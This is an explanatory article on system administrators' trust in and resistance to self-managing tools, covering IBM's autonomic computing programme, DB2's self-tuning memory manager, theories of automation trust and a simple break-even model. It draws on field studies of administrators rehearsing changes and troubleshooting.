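# System administrators' trust in and resistance to self-managing tools

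## System administration and the promise of self-managing systems

A system administrator configures, runs and repairs computer systems for others. The term covers specialists in databases, web servers, networks and security, as well as the site reliability engineers who run large internet services today. From about 2001, IBM and other vendors promised systems that would configure, repair and tune themselves, an idea IBM called autonomic computing. Administrators would set goals and the software would work out the details. Administrators have used some of the resulting tools and switched others off. Researchers have tried to find out why, though their work is rather scattered.

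### The work and its risks

Much of a system administrator's job is upkeep. Haubert, in *Threats of Human Error in a High-Performance Storage System* (2004), lists installing and updating hardware, looking after backups, repairing failures, managing user accounts, and watching disks, processes and log files. Traditionally, a team of administrators assembles a service from existing software and then responds to events. O'Reilly's *Introduction* to the Google book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) points out that if people do this by hand, the team has to grow with the traffic.

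So administrators automate, and they did so long before IBM named the practice. Many work on the command line, typing commands and reading text output. They can put those commands into a script, a small program that repeats them. Haubert describes three degrees of automation for one task, the nightly backup. A simple script saves the administrator typing, at no loss to her. If the script also checks the log, she no longer has to read it, and she begins to lose her sense of what normal messages look like. If the backup runs on a schedule and alerts her only to errors, it can go wrong for months. The tape may hold no data, or the script may lack permission to read half the files, and nobody notices until the data is needed. This argument comes from a task analysis and has no measurements behind it, but it identifies something administrators stand to lose. Researchers call it situation awareness,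 which means knowing what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next.

The stakes are highest on the production system, the live system that customers or staff depend on, and change is the main danger there. Google's reliability engineers found that changes to a live system cause roughly 70% of outages. According to the O'Reilly chapter, this creates conflict between developers, who want to launch features, and operations staff, who want nothing to break while they are on call. Operations staff therefore require reviews before launches, sometimes with a check for every problem that ever caused an outage. This caution is easily mistaken for dislike of new tools.

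Outages are expensive. *Annual outage analysis 2026*, by Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026), reports on surveys of data-centre operators by the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability. In the 2025 survey, 57% of respondents put the cost of their latest major outage above $100,000, and one in five put the cost of their latest impactful outage above $1 million. Estimates of how many outages involve human error depend on the method of counting. Ganek and Corbi, in *The dawning of the autonomic computing era* (2003), attributed about 40% of outages to operator error. Donnellan and colleagues never treat human error as the primary cause, but they find it a contributing factor in nine outages out of ten. Ganek and Corbi worked for IBM and were making the case for its autonomic computing programme, but they blamed the complexity of the systems and the pressure to decide within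 seconds, not the operators' training.

Administrators protect production systems by rehearsing changes on test copies and confining them to a change window, an agreed period when a brief interruption does the least harm. In *Usable Autonomic Computing Systems* (2004), an IBM field study, Barrett, Maglio and colleagues describe a site where each change passed through three environments before reaching the live system: a sandbox with no data, where anyone could try anything; a test system with sample data and applications; and a staging server that exactly replicated production. Administrators could spend a week preparing a handful of commands. In rehearsal, they checked that the commands worked, practised fixing problems, and timed the steps so that the job would fit in the window.

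Self-managing features, which change a running system without a person approving each change, do not fit easily into this routine. They act whenever their calculations trigger a change, which may be during working hours.

### What IBM promised

Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, introduced autonomic computing in a speech to the National Academy of Engineering in March 2001. A month later, IBM's server division announced a project to build it, and in October Horn set out the full argument in a manifesto, IBM's *autonomic computing*. He argued that computing systems were becoming too complex for the available people to run, and would eventually be too complex for anyone to run. He proposed building systems that work like the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and temperature without conscious effort.

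The manifesto lists eight characteristics of such a system, the last of which is that it hides its complexity from the user. In one of its illustrations, an imagined company sells computing like electricity, and software does "over 95 percent" of systems administration, leaving people to handle the exceptional cases. That figure describes an imagined future and was not measured. Hidden complexity suits a shop assistant using a till, but it may not suit an administrator who has to explain at 3 a.m. why the tills have stopped.

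A more technical statement followed about fifteen months later, from Kephart and Chess, in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003). They describe four aims:

- Self-configuring: components install and connect themselves according to high-level policies, and the rest of the system adjusts to them.
- Self-optimising: the system keeps looking for better settings, in software that may have hundreds of them.
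- Self-healing: the system detects, diagnoses and repairs faults in hardware and software.
- Self-protecting: the system defends itself against attacks and spreading failures, and uses early warnings to head them off.

All four work through a loop. Kephart and Chess pair each managed element, such as a disk, a server or a database, with software they call an autonomic manager. The manager monitors the element, analyses the data, plans a change and executes it, drawing on a shared store of knowledge throughout, and then starts again. In their main example, an accounting system upgrades itself with five new software modules. Within minutes, automatic tests find faulty output from three of them, and the system returns to the old version. A diagnostic component then analyses the logs, infers which module is at fault and sends a report to a developer.

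People still set the goals for self-managing systems. Kephart and Chess expected these systems to greatly reduce human error, but also to magnify the consequences of any mistake in the goals, and they expected such mistakes to be very hard to trace.

They expected administrators to hand over control gradually. Automation would first collect information, then give advice, and then act as people came to trust it more. Ganek and Corbi divided this progression into five levels.

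| Level | What the software does | What the staff do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic | Produces data from many separate sources | Manage each component separately |
| 2. Managed | Gathers the data in fewer places | Analyse it and act |
| 3. Predictive | Finds patterns and recommends actions | Approve and start the actions |
| 4. Adaptive | Takes the actions itself | Check performance against agreed service levels |
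| 5. Autonomic | Follows business policies | Set and alter the policies |

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for trust. Level 3 is recommend-only mode, in which a tool proposes a change and a person decides whether to apply it. At level 4, the tool applies changes without waiting for a person to decide. Ganek and Corbi expected this step to come as people grew more comfortable with the tool's advice, but they offered no evidence for that prediction. *IBM's autonomic goals* (Nextgov, 2004) noted that other vendors were also selling self-management, each with its own vision of how to achieve it.

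### A database that resizes its own memory

A real database product illustrates the loop. A database divides its memory among several uses. Buffer pools hold copies of data so that the database does not have to read them from disk, and other areas are used for sorting, tracking locks on records, and storing compiled queries. Memory given to one use is unavailable to the others. The best division changes during the day, since many businesses process short transactions in office hours and run heavy reports at night.

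Feedback methods for tuning memory are older than IBM's slogan, and *Towards Self-Tuning Memory Management for Data Servers* surveyed a range of them in 1999. IBM built one into version 9 of its DB2 database, released in 2006. *The Self-Tuning Memory Manager (STMM)*, an IBM white paper by Garcia-Arellano, Storm and Taylor, explains how it works.

1. Monitor. The tuner holds the memory settings still and collects data, by default for 180 seconds.
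2. Analyse. It estimates how much each area would gain from extra memory.
3. Plan. It works out a small transfer, here from a buffer pool to the sorting area.
4. Execute. It makes the transfer while the database runs, and saves the new sizes to disk so that they survive a restart.

In the next round of monitoring, the tuner checks whether the transfer had the predicted effect. It moves memory in small steps to prevent large swings in performance, and usually reaches a reasonable configuration in about twenty rounds, or an hour. If the administrator also lets it adjust the database's total memory, the tuner can take memory from the rest of the machine or give it back, as IBM's *Self-tuning memory* describes.

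Recommend-only mode would put a person between steps 3 and 4. The tuner would display its proposed transfer and wait. The administrator could compare it with what she knows about tonight's reports, try it on the staging server, save it for Sunday's change window or ignore it. She would keep control and learn something about how the tuner behaves. But the advice may be useless by Sunday, because the daytime work came back the morning after she received it. When a workload keeps shifting, waiting for approval loses most of the benefit.

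The tuner can change settings on its own up to 120 times an hour, too often for an administrator to review. In IBM's laboratory, it raised throughput on a standard transaction workload from 783 transactions per second with the factory settings to 2,385. The testers then switched it off and kept its final settings, and the database reached 2,423 transactions per second, compared with 2,419 for settings that experts had tuned by hand, a job that usually takes weeks. However, IBM was testing its own product, and the tests measured speed, not the effects of the tuner's mistakes, which administrators also want to know about.

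Four words that people often run together come apart in this example.

Trust is the belief that a tool will do what is needed when the user is exposed to the consequences. Our administrator is exposed because she gets the call if the tuner leaves the buffer pools short of memory. Reliance is letting the tool act, or acting on its output, whatever the user believes about it. DB2 9 turns the tuner on in every new single-partition database, so an administrator can rely on it without having heard of it. In a database upgraded from an earlier version, the tuner is off until someone turns it on, so the administrator might trust it completely without relying on it.

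Overriding automation means reversing, blocking or replacing an action that it has taken or would take. The administrator can fix the size of one memory area and let the tuner manage the rest, or turn the whole feature off with a single command that takes effect at once. A workaround gets the job done without the supplied tool. For example, she might leave the tuner off and write a script that enlarges the sorting area every evening and shrinks it early each morning. Such a script is weak evidence of distrust, though. Barrett and colleagues regard home-made scripts as a normal part of the work, since no tool designer can foresee every need.

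An "off" setting doesn't necessarily mean that an administrator has rejected the tuner. For sites with steady workloads and very skilled staff, Garcia-Arellano and colleagues themselves recommend running the tuner on a test system, watching its decisions closely, and switching it off before production so that nothing changes afterwards. An administrator who does this has relied on the tuner's output while keeping the tuner off the live system, but a count of settings would classify her as a non-user.

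The same tuner could cause an automation surprise, an action by automation that its operators did not expect and cannot at first explain. Its inaction can be just as surprising. With few exceptions, the tuner needs at least two memory areas to move memory between, so an administrator who fixes their sizes one by one can accidentally stop it. The main setting still reads "ON", and only a detailed query shows that the tuner is "Inactive".

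### What existed when the research began

Few fully autonomic products were in use when researchers made the first field studies of administrators. In 2003 Ganek and Corbi put most organisations at level 1 of their scale. That April IBM announced a blueprint and a set of building blocks for developers, including a tool for combining log data from different systems. A year later White, Hanson and colleagues pointed to two prototype systems in *An Architectural Approach to Autonomic Computing*. Barrett and colleagues looked at the two features that IBM then called autonomic in WebSphere, its software for running web applications. One analysed performance in a test environment and suggested actions, and the other matched events from different logs, but both left it to people to act. Narrower kinds of self-management did exist, such as error correction and internet routing, which the 2001 manifesto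 cites as precedents. IBM's marketing claimed far more progress than this. The *AC Practical Roadmap Whitepaper*, online by 2007, declared that the era of self-managing systems had arrived while describing a "first wave" of components and tools.

The early field researchers therefore watched people using ordinary tools and inferred what autonomic ones would need. They observed that administrators rehearse changes, and inferred that administrators will also want to rehearse the goals they give to an autonomic system. This inference is sensible, but it needs a different kind of evidence.

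Research on administrators' trust in self-managing tools takes several forms. Theories of trust predict when people will rely on automation too much or too little, but these predictions need testing on administrators. Observation reveals habits that people would never think to mention, though usually at only a handful of sites. In interviews, administrators explain their reasons as they remember them. Surveys reach more people, but the trust people report may not match what they do. Experiments can isolate a cause, but they use simulated systems where mistakes don't harm real customers. Usage records show how much administrators rely on automation across many real systems, but not why they chose a setting. Incident reports describe overrides under real pressure, but only in cases that went badly enough for someone to write them up.

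## Theories of when operators rely on automation and when they refuse it

Psychologists studied people who supervise automatic machinery long before IBM proposed self-managing computers. Their subjects ran process plants, flew aircraft or worked on simulations of both, and very few administered computer systems.

### The work that automation leaves behind

Designers of industrial control systems often saw the human operator as the unreliable part. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating for this reason can make the operator's job harder. A designer who automates everything possible leaves the operator with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. These tasks are usually watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

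Even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators log the readings doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also can't check the computer's decisions as it makes them, however hard they try, because the company installed it to decide faster than a person and take more into account. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

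Taking over is harder still, because skills fade without practice and a former expert who has only been monitoring may be a novice again when something unusual goes wrong. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, which someone answering an alarm cannot do. Experimenters have since measured this "out-of-the-loop" problem. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

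Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. A self-tuning database might hide one by giving more and more memory to an area that a faulty program keeps filling. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. If people had to check a computer's decisions in detail, she wanted it to use methods and a speed they could follow, even if that was less efficient. DB2's memory tuner works too fast for people to follow.

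The paper covers refusal in less depth, but two of its examples are suggestive. At one automated plant, operators on the night shift switched the process to manual unless management was present. Bainbridge connected this with skill, because an operator who stays in practice knows he can take over, while one who only monitors has a boring, responsible job and no way to stay fit for it. This is a single anecdote about an unnamed plant, but it suggests that people may override automation they consider perfectly reliable. In the other example, the researcher Sinaiko remarked in 1972 that operators left decisions to the computer when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy, which complicates the case for automation as relief for overworked staff.

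Bainbridge's review also contains a warning about recommend-only mode. In one study, operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

### Too much reliance and too little

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named three problems in how people use and deploy automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, for instance by ceasing to monitor it. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without regard for how people will perform afterwards, and it can lead to both misuse and disuse.

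They identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and traced many of them to designers who ignore how rare the fault is. When faults are rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms, as some invented figures show. Suppose a self-healing feature checks a server 100,000 times, and the server is faulty in 100 of those checks. The feature detects 99% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy checks, so it detects 99 faults and raises 999 false alarms. If it restarts the server at each alarm, about ten of every eleven restarts are unnecessary, and an administrator who understands the feature well could reasonably turn it off.

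"Disuse" is a risky label because it implies that the person should have used the tool, and an observer can only know that by knowing how good the tool is in that setting. Lee and See's theory in *Trust in automation* (2004) centers on how trust compares with what the automation can do, and they call trust calibrated when the two match. In their account, overtrust leads to misuse and distrust to disuse. They advise designers to aim for appropriate trust, which sometimes means less trust.

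Lee and See also explain why reliance does not always follow trust. An operator may trust a tool but have no time to set it up. Operators who trust themselves more than the automation also tend to choose manual control. This tendency should worry vendors, since administrators are experts in the tasks that self-managing features take over.

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into three kinds. Performance is what the automation has done so far, process is how it works, and purpose is what its designers built it for. Trust that rests on only one of these is fragile. An administrator who knows only that the memory tuner has worked well for a year has no other reason to trust it the first time it works badly.

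Much of their evidence about faults comes from simplified simulations, including one of a pasteurisation plant. Trust fell after a fault and recovered gradually, and the automation's worst behaviour influenced it most. The predictability of a fault mattered as much as its size. A small fault with erratic results reduced trust more than a large but constant error, because operators could learn to work around the constant one. When automation began unreliably and then improved, trust stayed lower than its later performance justified.

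The part of the theory that matters most for self-managing tools is a feedback loop. People rarely use a tool they distrust, so they learn little about it and their trust cannot grow. This loop is harder to escape with tools that act than with tools that only supply information. An operator can ignore information and still see whether it was right, but can observe how well an automatic pump controller works only while relying on it. Lee and See suggest this as one reason why trust fails to recover fully after a faulty controller improves, and why operators tend to settle into fully automatic or fully manual control.

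They also noted that researchers had not yet considered groups of people who share responsibility for automation. Most teams of administrators share responsibility in this way.

### What changes when the system manages itself

An administrator using conventional software can usually connect a result with the command that caused it, but a self-managing system follows standing goals and may act hours or weeks after she sets them. Russell, Maglio and colleagues (2003), in *Dealing with Ghosts*, concluded that people must be able to understand a system's autonomous actions and to review, revise and alter them. Since nobody asked for the particular action, the system must be able to explain what it is doing and why. The paper analyzed design requirements and left open whether good explanations would lead administrators to rely on the system more.

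Kaminski, Agrawal and colleagues, in *&lt;username&gt;, I Need You!* (2005), doubted that explanations would be enough. They compared an autonomic system to a subordinate with standing orders. A manager wants a subordinate to report clearly, but also to show initiative and know when to ask for help. Delegating a complex task is pointless if the subordinate seeks approval at every departure from routine. In their design, the system's choice to act or ask depends on how urgent the problem is, how closely it resembles earlier ones, whether the proposed action can be undone, and how often the system has interrupted people lately. It might make a reversible change and send a low-priority email afterwards, but send an instant message asking for approval before an irreversible one.

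This is a position paper, and its idea had not yet been tested on users. Still, the idea improves on a single switch between acting and recommending, because the same tool can do both, depending on how serious a mistake would be.

### When automation costs more than it saves

All these theories explain refusal by psychology or design, but cost may also be a reason. Brown and Hellerstein, of IBM's own research division, argued in *Reducing the Cost of IT Operations* (2005) that automation can make administration more expensive. They identified three costs that its promoters overlook: maintaining the automation itself, preparing its inputs in a strict format and testing them, and dealing with errors that are larger in scale and harder to recover from.

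Their example is installing software on servers. By hand, an administrator checks each server, configures the installer and runs it. With automation, a specialist first builds a package, which contains the software and a tested procedure for installing it anywhere. The work on each server shrinks, but the package is a fixed cost, so automation pays only if

number of servers > cost of building the package ÷ hours saved per server.

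At IBM, building a complex package for automated installation could take more than 100 hours. Brown and Hellerstein estimated that a complex installation took 10 to 20 hours per server by hand and 1 to 5 hours with automation, most of it spent dealing with errors. Automation therefore saved 5 to 19 hours per server, so a package that took 100 hours to build would break even at about 5 to 20 servers. In the data centres they studied, a quarter of packages went to fewer than 15 servers. They concluded that 15% to 30% of the installations should not have been automated.

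About 19% of the requested automated installations failed, and at least 7% failed because of how the automation itself was configured, a problem that manual installation doesn't have. The failure rates and server counts come from real records, but the hours per server are partly the researchers' intuition. The tool was ordinary automation that an administrator had to start, so extending the result to self-managing features is an inference. However, Wu and Couch (2006), in *Experience Implementing an IP Address Closure*, likewise observed that most autonomic systems need a great deal of human labour and configuration before they become autonomous.

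The obvious remedy is to make servers more alike, so that each package serves more of them. But a bad package would then harm more servers, and departments may resist uniformity because they want control over their own machines. Brown and Hellerstein believed, without offering data, that administrators need a history of success with a tool and a clear understanding of how it works in order to trust it. That history is hard to build when tools are immature.

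### Who answers for the mistake

An administrator who delegates a task to software can still be blamed when it fails. Kaminski and colleagues included this in their comparison with managers, who answer for what their subordinates do. Haubert called the data loss from a silently failing backup "potentially job-threatening". According to a repost of slides credited to Alva Couch, a computer scientist at Tufts University, an administrator can lose a job when automation goes wrong, but the tool can't. Couch was not opposed to such tools, and gave a 2006 talk, *The Future of System Administration*, with a subtitle about learning to love them.

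An experiment that Lee and See review gives this argument some indirect support. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator, though the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust was a stronger predictor of delegation when participants thought they were delegating to a machine. One explanation is that they felt they shared responsibility with a colleague but remained fully responsible when they used a machine.

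### One surprise after fifty quiet weeks

Some simple arithmetic shows how blame, undo and the feedback loop fit together. The numbers are an illustration and describe no real site.

An administrator has a self-managing feature that saves her *s* hours a week and takes *m* hours a week to watch. Each week there is a chance *p* that it will do something harmful and unexpected, which costs her *L* hours. Leaving it on pays if

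*s* > *m* + *p* × *L*.

If a self-managing tool saves an administrator 3 hours a week, takes 1 hour a week to watch, and takes up 100 hours when it fails, using it saves time on average as long as *p*, the chance of failure in a given week, is below (3 − 1) ÷ 100, or 2%.

The administrator doesn't know *p*, the chance of a surprise in a given week, and has to estimate it from experience. If she first treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior), the standard estimate after *n* weeks with *k* surprises is (*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After 50 weeks without a surprise, the estimate is 1/52, or 1.9%, and she leaves the feature on. A surprise in week 51 nearly doubles it to 2/53, or 3.8%, and she switches the feature off.

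She needs 48 more clean weeks to bring the estimate back below 2%, but she can't get any while the feature is off. Lee and See's loop therefore arises here without any emotion or prejudice. Field researchers have described administrators who reject a tool after one failure, which is a sensible decision given these numbers.

Unjustified distrust of a feature lasts longer than unjustified trust, because an administrator who switches the feature off gets no further evidence about it. Suppose the true chance of a surprise is 1% a week, so that the feature is worth an hour a week to her. If many administrators ran it for 50 weeks, about 40% would have at least one surprise, and those who then switched it off would not learn that they were wrong. Now suppose the true chance is 3%, so that the feature isn't worth having. About 22% would see no surprise in 50 weeks and would keep it on, but they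 would go on collecting evidence and would probably discover their mistake.

In recommend-only mode, the administrator can gather evidence before she allows the feature to act. She can read what it would have done and count the weeks in which she would have approved. This evidence is weaker, because some harmful actions look reasonable when proposed. If she could recognise only half of the harmful actions in advance, she would need roughly 96 clean weeks instead of 48. Reading the proposals would also take up much of the time the feature saves.

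Changing *L* has a larger effect. Suppose a reliable undo reduces the loss from a surprise to 20 hours. Or suppose there is no undo, and she would give up another 100 hours of her own time to avoid being the person who left the feature on.

| Cost of a surprise | Break-even chance per week | After 50 clean weeks (1.9%) | After one surprise (3.8%) | Further clean weeks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
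| 20 hours, with undo | 10% | On | On | None |
| 100 hours | 2% | On | Off | 48 |
| 200 hours, with blame | 1% | Off | Off | 148 |

With undo, she could have had four surprises in those 51 weeks and still left the feature on. But undo helps only if she notices the problem in time and the harm is reversible. For example, restoring the old memory settings does not bring back customers who gave up during an outage.

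When she counts the blame she would face, she switches off a feature that has never failed. Her employer would lose only the 100 hours, so it would want the feature on at 1.9%. Each is right about what they stand to lose. More training or a better explanation of the algorithm would not settle the disagreement, but the employer could settle it by agreeing not to blame her.

The model treats *p* as fixed, although every software update can change it. It also omits the administrator's own mistakes. If she would cause a harmful surprise in 1% of weeks by doing the job by hand, only the feature's risk above that 1% should count. *L* is constant in the model, whereas Bainbridge's argument implies that it grows during quiet weeks as the administrator forgets how to take over. The model gives no value to learning, though a patient administrator might accept some risk now to find out whether the feature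 is any good. Lee and See also doubt that people make such decisions by calculation, since experts seldom compare options exhaustively and feelings strongly influence trust.

The uniform prior is also more pessimistic than most people are about a product they have just bought. It puts the chance of a surprise at 50% a week before any experience, so she would need 49 clean weeks before turning the feature on. But the factory setting matters even under a less pessimistic prior, because a feature that arrives switched on builds up its record before anyone has decided to trust it.

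### What the theories predict about administrators

Taken together, the theories and the arithmetic lead to predictions that evidence from administrators could contradict:

- Features that arrive switched on will have far more users than equally good features that arrive switched off.
- Administrators will let a tool make changes that they can easily reverse, and will insist on approving the rest, even when the tool is equally accurate at both.
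- After a harmful surprise, many will switch the feature off and leave it off long after the vendor has fixed the fault. Similar sites with the same tool will therefore divide into steady users and steady non-users. If those who have had a surprise keep the feature on as often as those who haven't, the feedback loop matters little.
- A small fault that nobody can explain will cost a tool more trust than a larger one with a known cause.
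- People who are on call for a system will be more reluctant to automate it than managers who are not, and the difference will be smaller where the organisation doesn't punish mistakes.
- The longer a feature has run without trouble, the longer its administrators will take to recover when it fails.

The theories conflict on how workload affects reliance. Sinaiko's remark implies that busy administrators will override automation more. Lee and See review experiments in which people with several tasks relied too heavily on dependable automation and missed its failures, so busy administrators might instead leave it alone and stop monitoring it. The same administrator could do both, ignoring the tool while busy with other work and taking control when the tool's own task becomes the emergency.

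## Observing administrators at work in data centres

Testing these predictions requires knowing how administrators work, and IBM knew little about this when it launched autonomic computing. In *System Administrators in the Wild!*, a 2010 USENIX conference talk, the IBM researcher Eben Haber recalled that even the company's tool designers were unaware of much that his group later observed. The group, based at IBM's Almaden Research Center in California, began its studies in 2002. It used ethnography, a method from anthropology in which researchers spend time among people and record what they do.

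The group's 2004 reports draw on six visits to large American data centres, where it watched 12 administrators over 25 days. Most of these administrators managed databases or web servers. At least two researchers went on each visit, and they usually followed one administrator a day. One took notes and occasionally asked a question while the other filmed, and the administrators often described aloud what they were doing. This produced about 200 hours of video. In *Design Guidelines for System Administration Tools Developed through Ethnographic Field Studies* (2007), Haber and Bailey report a total of 16 visits to six sites. The later visits also included security and storage administrators.

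Filming mattered because administrators did not remember their own work very accurately. *Studying Reactive, Risky, Complex, Long-Spanning, and Collaborative Work* (Kandogan, Haber and colleagues, 2009) compares a web administrator's ten-month work diary with film of him on one of those days. George, as the researchers call him, was filmed troubleshooting for three hours and spent 90% of that time working with one or another of ten people. The only sign of them in his diary was the word "we". Administrators' estimates of how often they override a tool therefore also deserve some caution.

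### Rehearsing a change

Christine, a database administrator, had to move some tables to another file system on a production server, which she had never done before. Her colleague Mike had notes and scripts from the last time he did it. They rehearsed on three test servers first, editing the script by hand each time to change the server name. During the last rehearsal, Christine accidentally deleted a semicolon that separated two commands. (All the names in these studies are pseudonyms.)

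The script produced errors and the administrators stopped it, but some of its commands had already run. No table existed, but they believed the script had created a faulty one. Every attempt to delete it failed, and they took the error messages to mean they had mistyped the deletion command. They searched the documentation and tried many other commands, some of them risky. According to Barrett and colleagues, it took over an hour to restore the server to its starting point.

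Because this was a rehearsal, the confusion harmed only a test server. But the rehearsal also helped cause the mistake, because the tools gave the administrators no way to move a script to another machine without editing it. They spent most of the hour working out what state the half-finished change had left behind. Anyone who interrupts a self-managing feature partway through a change would face the same problem, without having chosen the commands herself.

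Christine was cautious partly because her company's rules required it. The company ran databases for customers under contracts with heavy penalties for downtime outside the change window, and each change needed approval and a full set of rehearsals. Web and storage administrators rehearsed less strictly, but they still tried changes on a test system first. Administrators also knew that a serious mistake could threaten their jobs. One database administrator told Haber and Bailey's team, "If data is lost…that is when you write your resume."

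Administrators often needed other people's permission to act. Henry led a team that managed storage for 27 customers. When one of the storage systems reached a limit on connections, the only fix was to restart part of the hardware, which affected 50 to 60 servers running different applications. Henry told Kandogan and colleagues that getting everyone's approval alone took between a week and a half and two weeks. His team followed a four-week procedure for routine updates to the storage systems' internal software, which gave the customer a last chance to withdraw in the final week. Even if Henry had completely trusted a self-healing feature, he might still have been unable to let it restart hardware without other people's approval.

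Rehearsal also has limits. *Collaboration in System Administration*, a 2011 article by the IBM group, describes a web application that failed intermittently. The company put eight to ten experts in a conference room, with others on the phone, and told them to work on the problem until they solved it. They needed more than 80 days to find the cause, a subtle interaction between an application server and a database. They could not reproduce the failure on any test system, and detailed logging made the live system too slow to use at the loads that triggered the fault. A self-managing feature that responds to live load could pass every rehearsal and still fail in this way.

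### Second pairs of eyes and a one-minute delay

For critical operations, database administrators sat in pairs at one keyboard. Before running a command that could do damage, they asked each other "are you sure?", sometimes several times, and went ahead only when both were satisfied. Another database administrator, during a lull in a critical job, asked a colleague to go to his own office and run a simple procedure on a test system, because she was afraid of mixing up the two tasks and typing a command into the wrong window. One group had a joke award for whoever had most recently made that mistake.

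A home-made safeguard prevented one of the more serious mistakes. Two database administrators wanted to back up a live database without shutting it down. For long jobs like this they used cron, a Unix scheduler that runs the commands listed in a file at set times. Their file held all their usual commands, each disabled by a mark at the start of the line. To run one, they removed the mark, set the start time to a minute later and saved the file.

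This time, one of them enabled the wrong line and scheduled an offline backup, which would have shut down the database while the customer was using it. The right command was two lines away and differed by one letter. She noticed as soon as she had saved the file, removed the command within the minute, and checked the running processes and the logs to make sure the backup had not started. She told the researchers that she usually allowed more than a minute for catching such errors.

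Haber told the USENIX audience that when he first saw the video, he thought using a scheduler in this way was crazy. On reflection, he came to admire it because it laid out all the site's common commands exactly as needed and gave people time to change their minds, which very few graphical tools do.

A delay of this kind is a possible compromise between recommend-only mode and automatic action. The tool announces what it will do and then does it unless someone objects, so it keeps working at night when nobody is awake to approve anything. But the administrator caught her mistake because she had just made it and was still looking at the file. Nobody would be looking when a self-managing feature started a change by itself, and a minute's warning by pager may not be enough time to understand the change.

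### Status lights and home-made scripts

The IBM group repeatedly saw graphical tools that displayed "running" when the process that should have been checking had crashed. The screen still showed the last recorded status, with no sign that recording had stopped. Administrators therefore checked by typing commands such as "ps", which lists the processes running on a Unix machine at that moment. Haber and Bailey explain that a graphical tool runs continuously and can go on displaying old data after an internal fault, whereas a command runs on demand and usually gives either a correct answer or none. They suggest that graphical tools should display the time at which they collected each piece of information.

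The group's survey of 101 administrators also found a preference for the command line, which the field studies show was more than habit. Administrators needed speed as well as accuracy, and one with five minutes to save a crashing database could not wait for a window to fill with thousands of connections.

Administrators could make mistakes with commands too. Christine once stopped the wrong database process because each entry in a long list wrapped across several lines of her screen and she read the number from the wrong line. Her database had 25,000 tables with eight-letter names, many of them similar, so she always copied table names instead of typing them. A graphical tool would probably have helped in the case of the missing semicolon, because it would have had no equivalent of the semicolon to delete.

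Scripts let administrators combine trusted commands into tools of their own. One database administrator wrote scripts that collected data from many databases, published status pages and raised alarms. People across the organisation used them, although only one person maintained them. At another site, an administrator spent his own money on a program that scanned log files and paged him when it found signs of failure. Before he installed it, one of the systems had been effectively out of action for two days without anybody noticing.

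Some of these were workarounds for tools that did the job badly. Others filled a gap, since each supplied tool monitored only its own component. Either way, administrators who avoided a vendor's tool were not necessarily avoiding automation. Like a self-managing feature, a scheduled script acts without anyone approving each run, but its author chose every command and can read and change the script.

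This kind of trust is easier to explain than to justify, because an administrator can know exactly what commands a script contains and still be wrong about what it will do. The script with the missing semicolon was home-made. Many of the scripts contained fixed values that worked for only one task. They printed so much output that an error was easy to overlook, and they often left error handling to whoever ran them. Mike's notes included an instruction to check that the tables had been created properly, but no explanation of how to check.

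### George and the port

The group's most detailed case is about trust between people, but it also bears on what administrators might want from a tool that gives advice. George had to add a second web server outside a company's firewall and connect it to an authentication server inside. The two machines communicated through numbered ports, and the firewall allowed traffic through each port in only one direction.

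Maglio, Kandogan and Haber, in *Distributed Cognition and Joint Activity in Computer-System Administration*, reconstruct what went wrong:

1. George asked the network team to open port 7137 for messages going in to the authentication server, and port 7236 for messages coming out.
2. The installation command required an "internal port", which the manual did not explain clearly. George entered 7137, thinking that the new web server would send its messages through it.
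3. In fact, the setting meant the port on which the web server would listen for messages from the authentication server. The firewall blocked 7137 in that direction.
4. The installation finished without an error. The failure appeared only at a later step, on a different machine, in a message that did not say which server was out of reach.

He needed two and a half hours to fix it. He spent about 90% of that time talking to people, by phone, by instant message or in person, and only 6% typing commands. More than a fifth of the conversation was about the conversation itself, such as who should call whom.

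George consulted a technical support worker, among others, but expected little because in his experience support's answer to most problems was "reinstall, reinstall". Nearly two hours in, the support worker asked which ports the new server was listening on, which was the right question. George brought up the list, saw 7137 and muttered that this was the problem, then decided that it was fine and reported only the other port. When the support worker then asked whether he had the manual, George took this for ignorance, called him "totally useless" and soon stopped answering him. Maglio and colleagues think the support worker probably just wanted to double-check what he already knew.

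George's colleague Ted solved the problem because he could log in to the servers himself. Everyone else had to rely on George's reports, which were filtered through his misunderstanding. Ted told George by instant message to use port 7236 instead, ending with "DO IT!", and George refused. On the phone, Ted said "Trust me" and George kept asking why. George gave in after Ted admitted that they had both misunderstood how the system worked. Ted then offered to let George beat him up if the fix failed.

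Haber concludes in *Sensemaking Sysadmins* that George could not apply a solution without understanding why it would work, because he was the person responsible. That supports the demand for self-managing tools that explain themselves. But Maglio and colleagues also quote the explanation George gave the architect a few minutes later, which was so muddled that they doubt he understood the details. On that reading, he wanted an explanation before he would act, but was persuaded by one he didn't understand well. A tool could unintentionally lead administrators to accept bad advice in the same way, by giving plausible explanations.

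Ted's advantage is a safer basis for conclusions about software. In recommend-only mode, an administrator who can see only the tool's description of the system is in the same position as the support worker, who had only George's description. If the tool is wrong about the system, its description will contain the same mistake as its advice, so she needs another way to inspect the system.

### What the visits could miss

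George's single session in one office appears in at least six of the group's papers and talks, sometimes under other names. Haber's talk attributes the backup mistake to Christine and Mike, the pair who lost the semicolon, although the group had earlier given the people in that story different names. Haber and Bailey also combined some personal details in their portraits to protect the administrators' identities. The group eventually observed or interviewed more than 30 people and wrote about what it learned in the book *Taming Information Technology*, by Kandogan, Maglio and colleagues, but a reader who counts publications will still overestimate the number of independent cases.

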